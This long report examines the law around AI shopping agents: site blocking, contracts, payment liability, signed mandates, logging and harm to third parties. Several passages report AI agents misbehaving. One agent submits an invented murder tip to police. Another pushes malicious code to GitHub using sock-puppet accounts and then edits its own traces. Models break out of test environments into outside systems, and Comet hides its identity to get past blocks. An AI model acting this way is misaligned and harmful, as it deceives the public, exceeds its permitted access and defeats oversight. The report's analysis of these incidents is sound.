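The August ruling did not require Amazon to admit Comet. Amazon may still try to recognise and block agents by technical means, which is easy when an agent identifies itself. In November 2025, it added ChatGPT-User, the OpenAI program that fetches web pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, to the bots disallowed in its robots.txt file. A site uses this file to list the pages that bots should avoid. According to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), OpenAI's researchers link such programs to around 50 million shopping queries a day.

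A robots.txt file stops only the bots that choose to obey it. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file's rules aren't legally binding. Comet, which didn't identify its agent, could keep shopping while bots that identified themselves and obeyed the file stayed out.

The judges in Perplexity's appeal didn't need to decide whether it had disguised its agent, because a court considers authorization only after it has found access, and they found none by Perplexity. Amazon's separate claim under the CFAA's fraud provision also required access. The ruling therefore treats local agents the same whether or not they are disguised, and it gives providers no new reason to sign their requests with Web Bot Auth.

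Concealment doesn't always work. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, but Amazon still recognised and blocked it. Requests from a provider's cloud are probably easier to spot than requests from a customer's laptop. Shops that have to guess will also make mistakes. They may turn away people who use assistive software if they block anything that browses like a machine, and they may find it harder to tell a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password.

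Wu hopes that agreements will replace this contest, and points to shops and payment companies that are building ways to admit agents on negotiated terms. He doesn't think Comet's alleged disguise should count against Perplexity, because in his view Amazon was blocking the customer's choice of software while the customer's login remained valid. But if agent providers may evade every such block, a shop that can't reach an agreement with them, or win a claim for breach of contract or trespass, can act only against its own customers.

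## Purchases and contracts made by an agent

If a shop allows an agent on its site and the agent presses "Buy", the click may create a contract between the user and the shop, and may also give the user's bank permission to pay. Different laws govern the contract and the payment, so the results can differ. For example, a user may have to keep a pair of shoes under contract law but still win a dispute with the card issuer. Another user may owe a fraudulent shop nothing but still fail to get the money back.

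### Contracts that no person has read

American law accepted long ago that software can make a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts independently, without a person reviewing what it does. Three of its sections matter here:

- Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms. The shop's order system and the user's web agent can therefore agree a sale.
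- Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act. The shop can prove this in any way it likes, for example by showing that the order came through the user's login.
- Section 10 covers errors. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software can cancel if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. For most other errors, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake apply.

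Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The act has no comparable rule on errors.

Section 10 helps a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. It fits web agents poorly because the user's own software makes the mistake. Most shops also show a summary before payment, which gives a chance to correct the order, even though only the agent sees the summary.

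In 1999, a typical electronic agent might have reordered printer paper whenever stock fell below 50 boxes. Its owner had chosen that rule and could read it, so a wrong order came from a typing error or a bug. A web agent has to interpret a vague request and reads text written by strangers, so it can work exactly as its provider built it and still place an order the user never wanted. UETA's official comment says that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that act autonomously, and it leaves courts to adapt the definition. The comment helps to establish that a contract exists, but not how far an agent may stray from its instructions before the user can get out of the contract.

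### A model law for unpredictable software

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN body that drafts model laws for international trade, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that expressly covers unpredictable, or "non-deterministic", systems (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a contract remains valid even if no person reviewed any step of its formation. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

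Article 7 attributes an action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. An unexpected result doesn't change this. The official guide lists factors that may matter, including who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. In the shoe purchase, the user sets the task and receives the shoes, and these facts probably outweigh the provider's control over how the agent runs.

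Under Article 8, which countries may omit when they adopt the law, the shop can't rely on an order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the agent misreads the request and orders 42 pairs, both conditions may hold, since private customers rarely buy that many. If it orders one pair in size 41, the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the user is bound by the order. The guide extends the article to interference by third parties, so it could apply to an agent misled by a hostile review, but the outcome would still depend on what the shop knew or should have known.

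Some drafters thought the article unnecessary because existing law already had rules on mistake, and they feared that a special rule would interfere with those rules. The model law also does not settle what claims a user may have against the company that runs the system. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides contract terms drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL, but only for deals between businesses.

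### When a payment counts as unauthorised

A user who can't undo the contract may still dispute the payment. The table compares the main rules. The US entries follow *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) by Chargeflow, a company that sells shops protection against payment disputes.

| | US debit card (Regulation E) | US credit card (Regulation Z) | EU payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment is unauthorised if | Someone else made it without actual authority, and the user did not benefit | Someone else made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the user did not benefit | The payer did not consent in the form agreed with the bank |
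| Most the user can lose | $50 if reported within two business days, then up to $500; no limit on later transfers after 60 days from the statement | $50 | €50, or everything in cases of fraud or gross negligence |

The difficult case for agents is a user who willingly handed over access. Chargeflow says the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, officially interprets Regulation E to cover someone who gives a card to a relative or co-worker. If that person spends more than agreed, the cardholder is liable for all of it until the cardholder tells the bank, not just the person using the card, that the permission has ended.

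*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to AI agents and considers the question between user and bank largely settled. But Chargeflow points out that nobody has decided whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under the rule, and it found no CFPB guidance on agents as of November. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks may unintentionally end up covering agents' mistakes.

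For ordinary mistakes, Goodwin's conclusion seems more likely. The user gave the agent access if it counts as a person, or made the payment with it if it counts as a tool. The Ninth Circuit called Comet's agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026), although that ruling concerned access to computers, not payments. The argument is weaker when a criminal has taken control of the agent, because the user never gave the criminal access.

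*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes the result as a gap in Regulation E. The regulation classes payments as authorised or unauthorised, and neither category fits when a buyer allowed an agent to shop but did not approve the particular purchase.

### Approval in Europe

The EU relies more on checks before the payment. Under its second Payment Services Directive, banks must normally apply strong customer authentication to online payments, which means the payer confirms with two different kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. This generates a code that is valid only for one amount and one payee, so if either changes, the payer has to approve again. A user whose agent was about to overspend would see the real total in the banking app and could refuse before paying. Banks may skip the check for some small or low-risk payments. If a bank skips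 it and the payment is unauthorised, the payer generally owes nothing.

Card issuers check many payments using 3-D Secure, which FBT Gibbons describes. The issuer examines up to 150 pieces of data, including the device, the internet address and the typing rhythm. An agent in a data centre has no typing rhythm and an address that no shopper would have. The issuer therefore tends to ask for a code or a fingerprint, which the agent can't supply, and the purchase fails unless the user steps in. An agent in the user's own browser should look more normal to the issuer.

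A Payment Services Regulation will eventually replace the directive. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the regulation in November 2025. It would make payment companies refund more victims of fraud, including people deceived by criminals posing as their bank. The directive still governs payments today because the regulation has a long transition period, and neither was written with shopping agents in mind.

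In the UK, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with the payment company. Someone else may start the payment, so an agent can do it. The dispute is over whether the payer's consent covered a particular purchase. The Treasury asked in July whether the rules on consent and liability should change for agents. Chargeflow reports that the consultation closed on 6 October and that the Treasury had published no response by mid-November.

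### The agent buys the wrong size

The user asked for size 42, but the agent ordered size 41 for $112, and the shop delivered it. Courts seldom release a buyer from a contract because of a mistake that the seller had no reason to notice, so this contract probably stands.

Returning the shoes is the obvious remedy. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. American shoppers have no such general right and depend on the shop's policy. An agent that picks a final-sale pair to save a few dollars could therefore cost its user the full $112. Goodwin asks whether a provider should make its agent check with the user before accepting a no-returns rule. Checking every time would reduce disputes but make the agent less useful.

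The user's bank will probably treat a debit payment as authorised. A user who paid by credit card has slightly more recourse, because Regulation Z allows disputes over goods that the buyer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The claim is weak, since the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered, but Goodwin expects disappointed users to frame their complaints this way. When such a dispute succeeds, the card issuer credits the user and, in practice, the seller loses the money. A seller with too many disputes can face penalties or lose its payment processor.

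The user or the shop therefore usually bears the loss. Large shops can pass the loss on to the agent provider by contract, but a small shoe shop rarely has the bargaining power. The user could also claim against the provider, but few people will sue over $112.

### The agent pays $180

Now the agent buys the right size but pays $180, despite the $120 limit. The shop never saw the limit, and $180 is an ordinary price for running shoes. Under both UETA and the model law, the order probably counts as the user's.

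Payment law gives users little relief either. If the CFPB's reading applies to agents, a debit payment is still authorised even if the agent exceeded its limit. For credit cards, the test is apparent authority, which depends on how the arrangement looked from outside, and an agent that signs in to the user's account with a saved card looks authorised. According to Chargeflow, no regulator has yet applied either test to an agent.

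Visa released its own framework for agent payments on 18 April, as Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti reported in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (2026). According to Chargeflow, the 24 October edition makes the cardholder responsible for any action that a registered agent payment provider takes. It also requires the provider to use only criteria that the cardholder has defined. In the $180 purchase, the provider broke this requirement, but the cardholder is still responsible for the payment. Visa can disqualify the provider, but that won't return the extra $60. Visa's rules can't cancel users' rights under federal law, but those rights may not cover this purchase.

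The user's best claim is against the provider, because the limit was explicit. Goodwin writes that the statutes do not settle this dispute, so courts would apply general legal principles to "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist". Goodwin contrasts explicit limits with conditions that nobody mentioned. For example, an agent might book a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags, which meets every criterion the user gave but which hardly anyone could use. The user's instructions similarly did not address the delivery charge that brings the $112 shoes to $121, but a price of $180 plainly breaks them. The provider could still reply that the user now owns shoes worth $180 and has lost very little.

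### The agent pays a fake shop

In 2025, soon after Perplexity released Comet, the security company Guardio ran the fake Walmart test that Iqbal recounts. According to Guardio's *Scamlexity*, the researchers created the store with a single prompt to an AI website builder and opened it in Comet themselves. In the runs where Comet paid with the saved card, its agent worked from the page's HTML. The site contained several signs that it wasn't Walmart, but the task didn't include checking them. Google's Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous sites built into the browser, didn't block the page either.

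In other runs, Comet refused or handed the checkout to the user. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, doesn't say how many runs there were, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The test also began with the user already on the fake site, so it doesn't show whether an agent would find such a shop by itself. Fake shops are a real threat, though. Malwarebytes' *We found 120 fake Walmart stores trying to steal your credit card* (2026) advises shoppers to check the address bar, because a genuine Walmart sale wouldn't send them to an unfamiliar .shop domain. An agent that shops for a user has to make this check on the user's behalf.

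If the shoe agent pays $112 to such a shop, the user owes the criminal nothing under contract law, since fraud makes the contract unenforceable against the victim, but this is little help once the criminal has disappeared. With a credit card, the user can dispute the charge because the shoes never arrived. The card company would then try to recover the money from the fake shop's payment company, which bears the loss if the shop's account is empty. With a debit card, the bank may say that the user authorised the payment. Regulation E gives no general right to a refund for missing goods, so the user would depend on the card network's dispute rules.

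The criminal also has the card number and may use it again. These later charges are much easier to classify, because the user never gave the criminal permission to make them. The bank has to refund them, apart from the user's limited share. Protection for debit cards shrinks the longer the user takes to report the charges, and a user who believes the shoes are on the way may not look at the account for weeks. Malwarebytes tells victims to contact the card issuer immediately and to look for small "test" charges.

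The user could also argue that the provider should have prevented the purchase. Comet's refusals in some runs would support this argument, because they show that the software could detect the fraud.

### What signed mandates add

Payment companies want to leave less of this to argument afterwards. In their schemes, software signs or restricts parts of the purchase in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to recording the user's own wishes. Under the original design, which FBT Gibbons outlines, the shoe purchase could go as follows:

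1. The user approves a statement of what the agent may buy: one pair of running shoes, size 42, for at most $120 with delivery. The user's device signs it. This is the intent mandate.
2. The agent finds a pair, and the shop prepares a basket with the exact product, size and total.
3. If the user is present, the user checks the basket and signs it as well. This is the cart mandate. If the user is asleep, the purchase has to rely on the intent mandate.
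4. The payment companies receive evidence of the approval along with the payment.

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April. Chargeflow reports that the specification is still in development, now speaks of checkout and payment mandates, and has a newer version for payments when the user is absent. The other schemes cover different things:

| Scheme | What it signs or restricts | Who does this | When |
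|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's limits and the exact basket | The user, through a device | Before the search, and again before payment if the user is present |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa's approval of the agent, a link to a known customer, and a fingerprint of the payment details | The agent's software | When the agent visits the shop and pays |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A payment token for one registered agent, one consumer's account and its permissions | Mastercard | Before the agent shops |
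| Stripe and OpenAI's protocol | A payment token for one shop and one basket total | The payment company | At the checkout |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains how Mastercard's scheme links a token to an agent. Mastercard and Google have since developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that connects the user's identity and instruction to what the agent did.

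In the wrong-size case, the result depends on which statement the user signed. If the user was present and approved a basket with size 41, the signature helps the shop. If the user signed only the request for size 42, it helps the user. The signature does not change the law, but it may change who wins under it. A shop that receives a signed request for size 42 along with an order for size 41 should notice the difference. Article 8 of the model law requires such knowledge, and the outcome under the law of mistake usually depends on it too.

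The mandates help most with the $180 purchase, because software can compare the price with the user's limit before any money moves. FBT Gibbons says that Visa's protocol rejects spending beyond the user's limits at this stage. This works only if the system making the comparison receives the limit in a form it can read, which an instruction like "don't spend too much" does not provide.

A fake shop is harder to stop. The user, or the agent within its mandate, can validly sign a basket that a criminal has prepared. Visa's signatures assure the shop that the agent is genuine, but here the user needs assurance that the shop is genuine. Tokens can limit the damage if they work only for one shop and one total, because the criminal then gets $112 but no card number to use again. The criminal also has to get into the scheme as a merchant, which is harder than putting up a website.

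All of this applies only where the shop, the agent and the payment company take part. An agent that types a saved card number into an ordinary form, as Comet did, uses none of it. The security firm Arkose Labs, cited by Chargeflow, found a verified Web Bot Auth signature in only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026. In the US, Mastercard is testing a score that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a payment. The score would be largely unnecessary if agents always declared themselves.

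Some agents use Coinbase's x402 protocol to pay websites in stablecoins (digital tokens that usually track the dollar) instead of by card. FBT Gibbons notes that these payments settle immediately and that x402 has no procedure for reversing them. A user whose agent pays a fake shop this way has no card issuer to ask for a refund.

### How networks, providers and regulators divide the risk

The card networks have added duties for agents but not a separate way to settle disputes. TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a vendor's newsletter, found no dispute code for agents in either major network's public guides. Part of the difficulty is that the networks divide purchases into those a customer makes at the time and those a merchant makes later under a stored permission. As FBT Gibbons explains, if an agent waits two weeks for a price to drop and then chooses the shop, its purchase fits neither category,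 because the customer is absent and the shop has no earlier permission to rely on.

Providers' terms tend to make users bear the losses from an agent's mistakes. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability, where the law allowed, at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. That would cover the $60 overspend, if a court found OpenAI responsible at all, but not a bank account emptied by a thief. Consumer law may override such terms, particularly in the EU. Goodwin adds that a provider that follows the card networks' rules can still face claims from its customers for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it.

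OpenAI has avoided the hardest cases for now by keeping the user involved in each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched for some US subscribers on 13 November, requires the user to approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID, according to Chargeflow. This stops the agent from paying an amount the user hasn't approved, but the user can still approve a payment to a fake shop. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and purchases approved in advance, which would again raise the question of what the user agreed to.

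American regulators have commented on AI agents but have so far issued no rules. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to escape blame. The same month, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability as one of the open problems in agent shopping. Chargeflow reports both statements. Bank Policy Institute's *AI Agents Raise New Questions Around Liability* reports that when a member of Congress raised the subject at a hearing, a witness from a banking trade group replied that the questions were "just beginning to be investigated".

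The EU may be the first to legislate. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November, would be the first EU law with rules for agents that buy for consumers. According to Chargeflow's summary of Article 26, the user would choose whether the agent must ask for confirmation of every purchase, some purchases, or none. For the shoes, the user could let the agent buy alone up to $120 and require confirmation above that. If the provider earns a commission from the shop, it would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation whatever the setting.

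The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this period as short for a law that would make companies redesign their websites. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Users wouldn't get their money back through a fine, however, and the proposal leaves the validity of contracts made by agents to national law.

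## Records of what an agent did

When an agent buys the wrong pair of shoes, who pays often depends on what each side can show afterwards. An investigator would want to know which agent acted, which version of the model and harness it was running, who gave it the task and in what words, what it had read, what it did, and who approved the action. This information is spread across several companies, none of which has all of it.

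### Who holds what

| Holder | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | Browsing history for a local agent, approval requests on the phone, the order confirmation | The model's version and the exact text the harness gave it |
| Agent provider | The user's request, the software version, the model's answers and the harness's actions | What the shop did with the order, and who was really at the keyboard |
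| Site operator | The account, the requests that reached its server, the order, perhaps a provider's signature | The user's instruction and anything the agent read on other sites |
| Payment firm | The amount, the shop, the time and the result of any identity check | The shoe size, unless a signed mandate includes it |

The record of what the agent read is the easiest to lose. A shop can delete a review, and its advertisements change between visits, so nobody can rebuild the page a month later unless the harness saved the text at the time. Some providers do not promise a complete record.

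It can even be hard to establish which agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If ten agents use the same key, the log shows the key but not which agent used it. The same problem arises when a consumer's agent uses the user's login or when a chain of agents passes on one token.

Companies also have reasons not to share their records. The provider's log may contain the best evidence against the provider, and a shop can't give a customer's data to everyone who asks. In the EU, users can demand a copy of their personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and companies normally have a month to answer. A user without such a right may have to sue to get the records.

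### A log of the shoe purchase

Suppose the agent orders size 41, the user complains, and the provider produces this log from 5 December 2026:

| Time (UTC) | Entry | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:03 | Request from user 7F3A: "Buy size 42 running shoes for under $120" | The task that the provider received | Whether the account holder typed it |
| 12:00:04 | Agent 58C1 starts, with its model and harness versions | Which software ran | Whether the same software would choose the same way again |
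| 12:01:10 | Page from shop.example, saved in full, with a review that says size 42 is out of stock | What text the model received | Whether the review was true, and who wrote it |
| 12:01:15 | Model's explanation: "42 is sold out, so 41 is the closest" | What the model wrote | Whether this is why it chose 41 |
| 12:01:16 | Click on "41" | What the harness did | Whether the shop registered the click |
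| 12:02:30 | Approval request: "Pay shop.example $118 for one pair of running shoes". Answer: yes | Someone with the user's phone agreed to the payment | Whether that person knew the size |
| 12:02:41 | Click on "Buy". The page shows order 50317 | The order went through | What the shop packed |

This is a good log by current standards, and it helps the user because it preserves the wording of the approval request, which left out the size. If the entry had read only "purchase approved", the provider could have argued that the user accepted size 41. The shop's stock records for 12:01 could show whether the review was false.

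The log's main weakness is that the provider wrote all of it and could have altered it after the complaint.

### Making changes visible

A tamper-evident log lets others detect a change, though it can't prevent one. The usual method links the entries through their hashes, or fingerprints. If the entries are e₁ to eₙ, H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value, the harness computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

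for each entry in turn. Every fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries before it. If the provider later removes the review from the third entry, h₃ changes, and so do h₄ to h₇.

The chain reveals an edit only if someone other than the provider already has the last fingerprint, h₇. Otherwise the provider can change the third entry, recompute the fingerprints from there on and present a chain that looks valid. The harness should send h₇, signed and dated, to the user's phone or an independent service as soon as the purchase is complete. The signature also prevents the provider from later denying that it issued that version.

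A large provider can combine millions of entries in a tree of hashes (a Merkle tree) and publish only the top hash. To prove that an entry is one of a million, it has to reveal about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The web already uses this method in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes wrongly issued website certificates. Anyone can inspect those logs, but an agent's log is private, so outsiders could compare only its published hashes.

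None of this ensures that an entry is true. A harness can leave out an event before it computes the fingerprint, or record something that never happened, and the chain will preserve the false version. Independent records are a better check. If the agent signs its order form under Web Bot Auth, including the optional digest of the contents, and the shop stores the signed request, the shop can prove that the provider's key signed an order for size 41, even if the provider edits its own log.

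Booth and colleagues asked the public in February how agents could verifiably log both their actions and their intent. Hash chains and signatures help make records of actions verifiable, but verifying intent is a different kind of problem.

### What a model's explanation is worth

A model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by predicting what text should come next. If the user asks a week later why it chose size 41, the model has only the transcript to go on, so it gives a plausible interpretation of the transcript, much as an outsider would.

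Experiments have shown that such explanations can be misleading. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models often followed this pattern on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers planted hints in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

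Rerunning the decision gives better evidence. The provider could give the same model version the saved page 100 times with the review and 100 times without it. If the agent nearly always picked 41 with the review and 42 without it, the review very probably caused the mistake, whatever the model wrote at the time. The provider can run this test only if it has kept the full text of the page and a copy of the old model.

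### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models, some of it on government websites. In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page seeking information about an unsolved murder. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model invented a sighting near the scene and submitted it. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story, reports that the model's instructions forbade purchases, logins and anything "destructive", but not submitting forms.

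Anthropic found the tip in its own test records on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which draws on other outlets, reports that Anthropic had been reviewing old transcripts since July but began with cybersecurity tests and left lower-risk ones until last. Anthropic says it informed the police as soon as its technical review was complete. It had stopped the test on the day it found the tip, so it could probably have sent a short warning sooner.

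The police could have learned very little on their own. The submitted form gave no name or contact details (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). The notification email went to spam, and nobody read it. Officers found the submission in their own records only after they met Anthropic on 8 October and knew what to look for. If a detective had opened it in July, it would have looked like a message from a cautious witness. The server may have recorded an IP address, but tracing that to a company can require a legal demand. A stored Web Bot Auth signature would have identified the provider at once, but it would not have shown that the sighting was invented.

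The transcript can establish only what Claude read and wrote. It can't confirm Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Novaknown, that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". That explanation may be right, but whether or not it is, the police received a first-person statement about a real murder.

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that Anthropic notified the department of the applications on 8 October, about five months after the first submission.

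Anthropic already had the records, but searching them took a great deal of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related search for cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a fourth, from January, because it left out some transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, which would take a person more than 17 years of nonstop work at one minute each.

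That search found no other case of similar or worse severity. The false tip came to light only later in September. Anthropic considers it significantly less severe than those incidents.

### Malicious code in a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident within days. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun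 on 25 July.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to its model Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The project's maintainer saw a proposed change to the code and several accounts pressing for its approval. The maintainer rejected the change without access to AISI's records, so the most important safeguard worked without them. But the maintainer had no reliable way to tell that a single agent had created those accounts. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which could have misled anyone who read the page later. This is a good reason to have the harness write the log and to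 store it where the agent can't change it.

GitHub's account records would not have been enough to tell which run took an action, because several runs could share an account. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI's transcripts could tell the runs apart. AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to inform the users it had contacted.

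AISI kept good records, but it was also lucky to catch this agent. It concedes that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it is now adding some. The alarm that caught this agent would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, since submitting one short form looks like ordinary browsing.

Even with complete transcripts, AISI could not say with certainty in August when the agent knew that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that the scenario was fictional. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

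Both cases come from tests whose organisers kept full transcripts. A consumer's agent may leave much less behind.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The detailed logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Both the providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

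A general web agent mostly falls outside these rules, because they depend on the purpose the provider intends for a system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not shopping. If an employer adapted a web agent to screen job applicants, the system could become high-risk, and the employer could take on the provider's duties.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May delay them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

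Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This could cover an incident involving a web agent built on such a model. But the Act reserves the term "serious incident" for events such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law, so an agent buying the wrong pair of shoes would not qualify.

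American state laws also focus on extreme harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act's definition of such an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Philadelphia tip probably didn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report similar incidents.

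These deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that never searches its logs may have nothing to report. If the false tip had qualified in California, the 72 days before Anthropic found it would not have counted toward the deadline, and the nine days afterwards would have been within the limit. The reports go to an authority, which may not be the party that received the false information.

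On 9 October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by requiring companies to disclose incidents, as first reported by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Companies must also notify affected parties and fix the problem, according to Stan. Aydogan notes that the announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent. Limiting liability would give companies a reason to look for incidents, but would not help with those they never find.

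### A log is also a record of the user's life

A log that explains why an agent bought a pair of shoes would contain the user's home address and shoe size. After a year of errands, the logs might also include medical results, bank balances and private messages, some written by friends who never agreed to use an agent. A thief who broke into the provider's archive would get all of this data at once.

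Courts can also demand such records. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered users uninvolved in the dispute and remained in force for several months.

The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Companies can still keep logs, but the possibility that something might go wrong is a weak reason to store every page an agent reads forever. A provider could keep a full record of payments, messages and account changes until the time for disputes has passed, and delete the text of ordinary pages much sooner. However, it might then delete a page that later turns out to have misled the agent.

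Alternatively, the user's device could store the page text, and the provider could keep only its fingerprints. In a dispute, the user reveals the relevant page and the provider checks that it matches the fingerprint. The harness should add a random value to each page before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could guess a short text and test the guess against the fingerprint. The user can delete a page without breaking the chain, but then loses that evidence.

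This would suit a dispute between the user and the shop, but it would be much worse for outsiders such as the Philadelphia police, because a provider that can't read its agents' logs can't search them for harm to other people. Anthropic could scan hundreds of millions of transcripts partly because so many came from its own tests and training. If it scanned customers' errands the same way, software, and sometimes employees, would examine what those customers had been reading and buying. Automatic scanning limited to consequential actions, such as submitted forms and sent messages, would expose less of the user's life. It could have caught the false tip if police tip forms were among the actions it checked.

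## Liability for harm to third parties

An agent can injure people who have never heard of its user or provider, whereas the user has accepted the provider's terms and can stop using an agent that works badly. Two disclosures in July 2026 made it urgent to decide who should compensate these third parties. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests.

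### Why hacking law may not apply

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did what the AI agent did would commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

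That replacement is the legal difficulty, because the CFAA punishes intentional access and nobody at either company decided to break in. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability normally depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to its company. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a CFAA charge under current law.

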